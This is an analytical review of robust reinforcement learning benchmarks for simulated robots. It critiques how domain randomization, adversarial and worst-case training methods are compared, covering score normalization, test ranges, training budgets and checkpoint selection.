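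At the mildest level, the robust methods scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones on average. Their lead was smallest at the most severe level, at 5.1 points, and both groups scored much lower there.

Part of this decline may come from the training range Chen and colleagues chose for domain randomization. For the running and hopping robots, they trained on changes of up to 10 percent, so three of the four test levels lay outside that range. A wider range might have kept more of the lead, perhaps with somewhat worse performance under mild conditions.

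The lead also partly reflects stronger underlying algorithms. One group of methods learns a model of the environment from recorded data and trains on futures it generates. This group scored 9.8 points above the average of the standard methods, but only 2.5 points above the algorithm they all extend (95 percent interval −0.3 to 4.9). Domain randomization and RARL, which train in deliberately altered simulators, gained 6.6 points over their own base algorithms (interval 3.8 to 9.6). Chen and colleagues average the two methods' results, so this figure cannot show whether random or adversarial changes work better.

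All of these headline figures are averages. The appendix tables list the test conditions, reference scores, training settings and average gains, but no minimum for any method. Chen and colleagues show the scores for single configurations only in charts. Each configuration changes one factor at a time, so even the lowest of those 220 scores would not cover combinations of changes. A robot that copes with strong gravity alone and with weak motors alone may still fall under both.

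### What a method claims to resist, and what it does resist

Developers usually design a robust method for one kind of disturbance. Chen and colleagues tested whether this predicts where the method does well, using 44 more configurations on the Hopper. Among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against false observations, scored best under disturbed observations, as its design would suggest, but also under disturbed actions. Domain randomization, which varies only the physics in training, scored best under changed physics and also when commands arrived late. Among methods that learn from recorded data, the best method depended on the kind of disturbance.

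A method's label is therefore a weak guide to its strengths. ATLA-SA-PPO also trained for about 5 million steps and the standard PPO policy for 2 million, so some of ATLA-SA-PPO's advantage may come from longer training.

Chen and colleagues found that several disturbances at once lowered scores more than any of them alone. For the Hopper, they combined changes in friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, noisy torques and a delay of one or two control steps. For a robot arm that pushes an object to a target, they combined changed physics with noisy sensors, irregular timing and a moved target. They tested the strongest method of each type, and both fell below half of their normal score.

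Changed physics did the most harm on both tasks. For the Hopper, the second most harmful disturbance was delay, which lowered the score by about two-thirds. For the arm, it was the moved target, which lowered the score by a quarter. Chen and colleagues explain that a late command makes a balancing robot fall, whereas it would only slow down many other tasks.

The combined tests draw their conditions at random from fixed ranges, so performance under the worst combination in those ranges could be far lower than the test results. Some draws may also make the arm's task impossible, since the links can weigh up to 32 times their normal mass while the motors have less than a fifth of their normal strength.

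### A drawer that opens at too high a price

A policy can also score well while failing in a way that the reward does not measure. In one of RobustRLlib's harder tasks, a Franka robot arm has to pull a cabinet drawer open by more than 30 centimetres. Chen and colleagues tested it under 14 conditions outside the training ranges, such as more slippery handles, a heavier cabinet and delayed commands. They also recorded a penalty, separate from the reward, for pushing the joints to their limits, with a maximum of 20 allowed per episode.

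SPiDR, a method that trains with such a budget, opened the drawer in 99.6 percent of episodes, and a policy trained with ordinary domain randomization did about equally well. But SPiDR stayed within the budget in 84 percent of episodes, while the domain-randomized policy never did.

A search for the lowest success rate would also have missed this, because the domain-randomized policy opened the drawer almost every time. A tester who cares about the joints has to include the cost in the return or report its worst case separately. SPiDR's 84 percent compliance is an average over the 14 conditions, so its compliance in the worst one may be much lower.

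A similar gap appeared with a walking humanoid, where the two policies with the highest returns kept it upright in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

### Is worst-case training worth its cost?

Kim and Sreenath (2026) report the most favourable recent evidence in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*. Their method, RAPO, extends PPO by training more often in simulated environments where the policy does badly and by giving more weight to bad next states within each environment. A limit on both adjustments keeps training from concentrating entirely on the worst case.

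One benchmark comparison used a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a cable and has to move it along a set path. In training, the load weighed at most 0.25 kilograms and the cable was at most half a metre long. In the harder test, the load weighed 0.5 kilograms, the cable was one metre long and the random forces could be twice as large as in training.

| Method | Error, training conditions | Error, harder test | Crashes, harder test |
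|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO lost almost no performance under the training conditions and had by far the smallest error in the harder test. The errors exclude crashed flights, which makes the methods that crashed most look better than they were, so RAPO's real advantage is probably larger.

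The crash rates are less certain because Kim and Sreenath report basing them on 20 episodes. Zero crashes in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent, which would not separate RAPO from domain randomization. The figures may combine several batches of episodes, since 12 percent of 20 is not a whole number. RAPO's developers ran the comparison themselves, and they report mean results in one harder environment rather than the minimum over a set of environments. A policy trained with domain randomization over loads of up to 0.5 kilograms would have been a stronger baseline.

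IWOCS had a much higher average worst-case score than M2TD3, which is further evidence that worst-case training can help. M2TD3's failures on easy sets may therefore be due more to M2TD3 itself than to worst-case training in general.

Domain randomization is simple, keeps a high average score and often has a worst-case score as good as M2TD3's, within the precision of the tests. It was at least as good on the HalfCheetah in both studies of three-parameter sets, and better when the range of friction was narrow. Adversarial methods can also fail badly in training, as RARL did on several robots.

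The correct reading depends on Θ. Domain randomization is probably enough when the return changes little across Θ, because a policy with a good average return then also has a good minimum return. Worst-case training can help more when a small part of Θ causes failures that barely affect the average, as with the light pendulum poles.

A team can check with little effort whether worst-case training is likely to help by first training with domain randomization and comparing the policy's average performance with its minimum. On the Hopper with a narrow range of friction, the average was 3,440 and the minimum 3,420, which left almost no difference for worst-case training to reduce. On the Ant with two varying masses, the average was 6,320 and the minimum 1,640, and M2TD3 raised the minimum by more than half of the difference.

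Robust training does not always raise the worst-case return, even when it is far below the average. On HalfCheetah with varying friction, domain randomization averaged 5,930 with a minimum of 3,190, and M2TD3 did no better in the worst case. Either M2TD3's training fell short or no policy could do much better at the worst-case friction. Training a specialist policy at only that friction value would help distinguish these explanations. If the specialist also earned about 3,200, further robust training would probably be wasted, while a return of 6,000 would show room for improvement, at least for a policy that can identify the friction.

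## Which choices make comparisons between methods misleading?

In the RRLS benchmark, domain randomization has an average worst-case score of 0.52 across five robots, on a scale where standard TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. Applying the same formula to the returns that Tanabe and colleagues published two years earlier, for the same five parameter sets, gives 0.11. Both scores are calculated correctly, but they depend on how well TD3 and M2TD3 happened to train. Several less visible choices can shift a comparison just as much.

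### A test range that leaves out the default robot

In the RRLS comparison by Zouitine and colleagues, the Hopper's default torso mass of 3.53 lies above the test range of 0.1 to 3.0, so the test never includes the robot the TD3 baseline trained on. This is not a misprint in RRLS, because Tanabe and colleagues list the same values and state in their appendix that every set contains the default except the Hopper's two- and three-parameter sets. The documentation from SuReLI, the group that publishes the RRLS code, cites their paper as the source of the ranges.

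The omission puts the baseline at a disadvantage. In Tanabe and colleagues' runs, TD3 averaged 3,010 on the default Hopper and 2,390 when only friction varied. When the torso was also lighter than the default, it averaged 1,540. Part of a robust method's lead over TD3 on this task therefore comes from its training with light torsos.

Two checks also stop working when the set excludes the default parameters. If the set includes the default, no policy's worst-case return can exceed the best return at the default. Adding a parameter also normally enlarges the set, so a fixed policy's worst-case return can't rise. But the Hopper's friction-only set fixes torso mass at 3.53, a value the two-parameter set excludes. The two-parameter set therefore doesn't contain the friction-only set, and a policy's worst-case return could rise when torso mass is added.

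Other ranges contain the default but put it close to one end. The Ant's front left leg has a default mass of 0.04 and a range of 0.01 to 3.0. If a test uses ten equally spaced values, the first two are 0.01 and 0.34, so nine of the ten make the leg more than eight times as heavy as the default. Domain randomization that samples uniformly from this range draws a mass at or below the default only about 1 percent of the time.

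A benchmark can avoid these problems by listing the default value beside each range, including it as a test point, and reporting the return there separately. When a range covers several powers of ten, spacing the test values by equal ratios works better than spacing them by equal steps. For the Ant's leg, equal ratios would put three of the ten values at or below the default.

### Corners that nobody checked

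The corners of these boxes combine extreme values. At one corner of the Ant's three-parameter set, the torso has a mass of 0.1 and two front legs have a mass of 3.0 each, so each leg weighs 30 times as much as the torso. Neither Tanabe and colleagues nor Zouitine and colleagues report checking whether any policy can do well there. The SuReLI documentation describes dividing each range into ten and mentions no filter for infeasible combinations.

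M2TD3's worst-case score on the Ant in RRLS is 2,323, averaged over ten policies. Apart from noise, at least one of those policies must have earned 2,323 or more in every environment on the grid, so every tested Ant environment is feasible at a threshold of 2,000. For the Hopper, the same reasoning shows only that a return of about 270 is achievable in every tested environment, so it is unclear whether the hardest ones are feasible at any useful threshold.

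Training a specialist at each of the eight corners for the five robots would take 40 runs, adding 16 percent to the 250 training runs the RRLS comparison already used. The lowest return may not be at a corner, so the tester should also train a specialist wherever the best robust policy did worst.

### A scale whose unit is a training result

RRLS converts a method's return v into the score

(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|.

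The normalized score is divided by the gap between two trained methods, which can be small by chance. On the humanoid stand-up task, M2TD3 had a worst-case return of 71,901 and TD3 had 64,577, a gap of 7,324, or only 11 percent of TD3's return. M2TD3's standard deviation across training runs was 24,317, which becomes 3.32 when divided by that gap.

On the Ant, M2TD3's standard deviation becomes 0.27 after rescaling. Before rescaling, its standard deviations are similar relative to its mean return, at 34 percent on the humanoid and 28 percent on the Ant. Dividing by a small gap makes the humanoid's look 12 times as large as the Ant's.

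With ten runs per method, the gap on the humanoid has a standard error of about 9,300, larger than the gap itself. The next table shows what would happen if M2TD3 had averaged 65,577 there, less than one standard error below its actual result, and all other returns stayed as published.

| Method | Humanoid return | Humanoid score, published | Five-robot average, published | Humanoid score, changed | Five-robot average, changed |
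|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 71,901 (changed to 65,577) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 64,887 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| RARL | 67,822 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 3.24 | 0.89 |
| NR-MDP | 48,318 | −2.22 | −0.58 | −16.26 | −3.39 |

RARL overtakes domain randomization although neither method's return has changed, and a slightly unlucky set of M2TD3 runs would have been enough to cause this reversal. M2TD3's average stays at 1.00 even though its return fell, because the formula gives M2TD3 exactly 1 whenever it beats TD3.

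If M2TD3 does worse than TD3, the absolute value in the formula gives M2TD3 a score of −1. This would happen on the two-parameter humanoid task in Tanabe and colleagues' results, where M2TD3's worst-case return was 65,000 and TD3's was 73,000. A score of 1 on that task would mean a worst-case return 8,000 higher than TD3's, which M2TD3 did not reach.

### The same returns with two winners

Chen and colleagues use fixed reference scores in RobustRLlib:

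100 × (v − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

For the running and hopping robots, R_min is the published return of a random policy and R_max is that of an expert. R_min and R_max are −20 and 3,234 for the Hopper, and 2 and 4,592 for the Walker.

The next table applies both formulas to worst-case returns from Tanabe and colleagues. DR stands for domain randomization.

| Task | TD3 | M2TD3 | DR | M2TD3, RRLS scale | DR, RRLS scale | M2TD3, fixed scale | DR, fixed scale |
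|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, narrow friction range | 2,840 | 2,880 | 3,420 | 1.0 | 14.5 | 89.1 | 105.7 |
| Walker, friction | 680 | 2,830 | 2,190 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 61.6 | 47.7 |
| Walker, friction and torso mass | 280 | 3,140 | 2,310 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 68.4 | 50.3 |
| **Average** | | | | **1.0** | **5.3** | **73.0** | **67.9** |

Domain randomization easily beats M2TD3 on the RRLS scale but loses to it on the fixed scale. On the Hopper, one unit of the RRLS scale is the gap of 40 between M2TD3 and TD3, so domain randomization's lead of 540 counts as 13.5 units. M2TD3 has larger leads on the Walker, of 640 and 830, but each counts as only 0.3 units. The gap of 40 is mostly noise, since the two means have standard errors of 320 and 220.

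These three tasks make the effect unusually strong, and the published RRLS comparison doesn't include the narrow Hopper set. But the humanoid shows the same weakness within that comparison.

### What fixed references and optimality gaps measure

Scoring against fixed references keeps a method's score from depending on how well other methods happened to perform, but a score of 100 can still mean different things on different tasks. In one of RobustRLlib's mazes, it means collecting goals as fast as the moving point physically can, while in another it means matching a standard learning algorithm under normal conditions. An average over both mazes therefore mixes two different standards.

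The reference returns are also those of the default robot. Suppose Policy B earns 1,800 on the slippery floor, where the best possible return is 1,900. Its score calculated with these fixed references is 56, which looks mediocre even though hardly any improvement is possible.

An optimality gap compares the return with the best achievable at the same θ. On the slippery floor, Policy B is 5 percent short of the best. On the high-friction floor, where it earns 1,300 and the best policy earns 3,300, it is 61 percent short. The measure therefore separates a hard environment from poor control. (Agarwal and colleagues use the same term for the average shortfall below a fixed target score, which does not make this distinction.)

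The drawback is that testers have to estimate the best return, except on tasks built around a known optimum, such as those of Ouerdane and colleagues. An underestimate makes every method look closer to optimal than it is.

None of these scales suits every purpose, so papers should report the raw return for each task and method. Zouitine and colleagues do this in an appendix, so readers can recalculate their scores. It is safer to report an average over robots alongside those returns than to rank methods by it.

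### Who trained on the test conditions?

A method that trains on the tested masses and frictions has an advantage over one that never encounters them. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge this when they separate algorithms that use only the nominal environment from those that can sample the whole set, and expect the first group to do worse. The methods in their comparison still differ in what they practise on:

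| Method | Masses and friction in training | Other help or disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Default | None |
| Domain randomization | Whole test range | None |
| M2TD3 | Whole test range | Return predictor receives θ |
| RARL | Default | Adversary applies forces |
| NR-MDP | Default | Adversary alters commands |

The rows for RARL and NR-MDP follow the paper's description of them as methods that disturb a robot around its default dynamics.

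Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) introduced NR-MDP in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. They reasoned that extra weight acts somewhat like an adversary pushing against the robot's motion, so training with altered commands could prepare a policy for changes in mass. In their experiments, the resulting policies coped with uncertain mass. In RRLS, NR-MDP had a lower worst-case return than TD3 on all five robots, which is evidence against relying on it over such wide parameter ranges. It also scored far below M2TD3, but partly because M2TD3 was trained on the test conditions.

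Even M2TD3 and domain randomization don't train with the same information. Neither policy sees θ when acting, but during training M2TD3's critic, the network that predicts returns, receives θ as an input. The critic for domain randomization doesn't, so it has to make one prediction for all robots. Tanabe and colleagues changed both the objective and the critic's information. Testing domain randomization with a critic that also receives θ would show how much each change contributes.

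Policies can also differ in memory. In RobustRLlib, ATLA-SA-PPO has a memory of 100 steps, which lets it detect persistent disturbances, while the standard PPO policy has no memory. PPO with the same memory would be a fairer baseline.

### Matched and held-out ranges

With matched ranges, a method trains and tests on the same Θ, which measures how well it works if the designers guessed the real range correctly. With held-out ranges, some test conditions lie outside the training range, which measures how well it works if the guess was too narrow. In RRLS, the same test range is matched for domain randomization and M2TD3 but held out for TD3.

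RobustRLlib uses both kinds of range under the same method name. For the running robots, the mildest test level lies exactly at the edge of domain randomization's training range. In a maze where friction resists a moving point, domain randomization is trained on friction forces of up to 7.5 newtons and tested on 10 to 40 newtons. An average over both tasks therefore mixes a test that partly overlaps the training range with one that lies entirely outside it.

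The drawer task has a clearer design, in which each of the 14 test conditions moves one factor beyond its training range while the rest vary as in training. For example, Chen and colleagues randomized the cabinet's mass by up to 20 percent in training and tested changes of 40 percent. They trained with delays of up to two control steps and tested delays of three and four steps.

DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO trained with randomization, but PPO and RAMU-PPO trained on the standard task. RAMU-PPO allows for uncertain dynamics in its estimates of reward and cost. Its results can be compared with PPO's, but it may have done worse than SPiDR-PPO because the two trained under different conditions.

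A fair table would group methods by the environments they could use in training and report matched and held-out results in separate columns. If a method can be combined with randomized training, the comparison should also include that combination.

### One method name, three algorithms

The name RARL covers versions with very different results. On the Ant with three varying masses, its worst-case return was −2,380 when Tanabe and colleagues built it on DDPG and −32 when they used the original TRPO algorithm. Zouitine and colleagues built it on TD3 and reported 960. The adversary in the DDPG version also differed by choosing masses instead of forces. A new method with a worst-case return of 500 would beat the first two versions but lose to the third.

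The baseline's training code also affects comparisons. Zouitine and colleagues used the original M2TD3 code, which learns from 100 recorded steps per update, but took TD3 from another library, with 256 steps per update. TD3's average return over the Ant's three-parameter set was 2,600 in their study and 316 in Tanabe and colleagues'. Because TD3 sets the zero of the RRLS scale, that zero can move by more than 2,000 points between studies.

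Comparing each method with its own base algorithm removes much of this confusion. Chen and colleagues report each method's gain over its base algorithm and its gain over the average of all six standard algorithms. The table gives both gains in points on the fixed scale, with 95 percent intervals for the gain over the base algorithm.

| Type of method | Gain over own base | Gain over standard average | Methods with a matched base |
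|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 | 3 |
| Online, altered simulator | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 | 2 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 | 1 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 | 1 |
| Offline, generated futures | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 | 3 |

Online methods interact with a simulator, and offline methods learn from recorded data. Methods that change the recorded data seem to gain 7.6 points, but the only one with a matched base algorithm did no better than that algorithm. Comparisons without a matched base algorithm can also hide a gain, as they did for offline methods that change the learning rule.

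The two columns don't always cover the same methods, because RFQI, RORL and RAMBO have no matched base and count only towards the second. The standard average also mixes online and offline algorithms, which ran on partly different tasks. The last row is the clearest comparison because all three methods in it extend the same algorithm, IQL.

### Training budgets, checkpoints and settings

Methods can take different amounts of computing time to run the same number of simulator steps. Chen and colleagues gave PPO 2 million steps and SAC 1 million, because PPO learns less from each step. On the Walker, PPO still took half as long as SAC (0.8 hours compared with 1.6).

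Adversarial methods add another ambiguity because the adversary must also be trained. In the main comparison, ATLA's policy trained for 2.5 times as many steps as PPO's, following the budgets in the original ATLA study. On the humanoid and drawer tasks, Chen and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of steps, but ATLA appears to divide them equally between its policy and its adversary, so its policy probably trained for half as long as PPO's. Learning curves plotted against both steps and computing hours would show whether a ranking depends on the budget.

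One method can outscore another just because of how its checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from some point in training, was chosen. Chen and colleagues tested the final checkpoint of most methods but used the best one for RFQI, following that method's original rule. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 7.7 points too high on average, which is similar to the gains in the table. All methods should follow the same rule, and if that rule selects the best checkpoint, the environments used for selection should differ from those in the final test.

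Comparisons can also mislead when one method's hyperparameters are tuned more than another's. In RobustRLlib's main comparison, PPO uses one learning rate on every task, while ATLA's policy uses a different one for each of the three running and hopping robots. This may have given ATLA an advantage unrelated to its adversary. Trying the same number of hyperparameter settings for every method on each task would remove any such advantage.

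Adversary strength is a setting too, and its notation can mislead. In Tessler and colleagues' version of NR-MDP, the robot carries out

(1 − α) × policy's command + α × adversary's command,

so α = 0.1 gives the adversary one-tenth of the control. Zouitine and colleagues attach α to the policy's command instead, so the same value gives the adversary nine-tenths. Their tables of settings cover TD3 and M2TD3 but not α, so readers can't tell how strong an adversary produced NR-MDP's low scores. Testing several strengths would show whether a method is weak in general or only at one badly chosen value.

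### Equal percentages are not equally hard

Benchmarks often compare changes in different parameters by using the same percentage for each. Suppose the Hopper's gait needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.55 to avoid slipping. Cutting friction by 40 percent, from 1.0 to 0.6, then has no effect, while cutting it by 50 percent makes the foot slip at every push-off. Cutting gravity by 40 percent affects every hop, because the robot stays in the air 67 percent longer at the same takeoff speed. A policy that copes with the 40 percent cut in friction but not in gravity isn't necessarily better at handling changes in friction than changes in gravity.

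RobustRLlib ranks the severity of changes by their numerical distance from normal. On a reaching arm, motors at one-tenth of their normal strength are in the third level, because 0.1 is 0.9 away from 1. Motors at twice their normal strength are in the fourth and most severe level, because 2 is 1 away. The same level also doesn't mean the same thing across tasks. The arm's mildest level cuts motors to 40 percent of normal strength, while the Hopper's most severe level cuts them only to 60 percent.

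Measuring how much the policy's input changes doesn't solve the problem, because a small change can hurt performance more than a large one. Chen and colleagues tested a model that uses camera images to control a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur altered the images by only 13 percent, but performance fell to a third of normal. Changes in brightness altered the images about seven times as much and had almost no effect on performance.

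Two attacks with the same numerical limit can differ in strength. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tests policies against small, deliberate errors in their observations and limits the size of the error to ε. For policies that choose from a list of actions, ε limits the error in each observed number separately, but for policies with continuous actions, it limits the length of the whole error vector. In the paper's driving task, which has 25 observed numbers, the first rule allows an error vector five times as long (√25 = 5). A policy with continuous actions could therefore look more robust at the same ε because it faced a weaker attack.

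Mohan and colleagues note that robustness claims are hard to compare because studies use different attack settings, limits and measures. A shared library helps only if readers check what its units allow.

One remedy is to base the size of each change on measurements of real machines. For the battery task, Chen and colleagues used logs from the physical robot, in which the usual delay was 83 milliseconds and the command error was 0.020 radians. They placed both values at the second severity level, so readers can tell which tests exceed normal operation. When no measurements exist, a tester can choose changes that each reduce the best achievable return by the same fraction, although this requires a specialist policy for each change.

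### How averaging over kinds of change hides the minimum

Chen and colleagues average scores over settings, then factors, then tasks. They evaluate online methods on six tasks. One of these, the Hopper, has three factors with eight settings each, so each Hopper setting has a weight of 1/8 × 1/3 × 1/6, or 1/144. If a policy scores 90 in every other Hopper setting but falls immediately when gravity is 40 percent stronger, the failure lowers its overall score by about 0.6 points.

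The reaching arm has only two factors with four settings each, so each of its settings has a weight of 1/48. A failure there counts three times as much as an equal failure on the Hopper simply because of how many settings the designers chose.

Reporting the lowest score for each factor next to the average would reveal such failures without new runs. A single minimum over all factors is harder to interpret because it is likely to come from whichever factor has the harshest range. If gravity varies by 40 percent and motor strength by 90 percent, the minimum will probably come from a run with weak motors, and a method that improves control under strong gravity may not change it.
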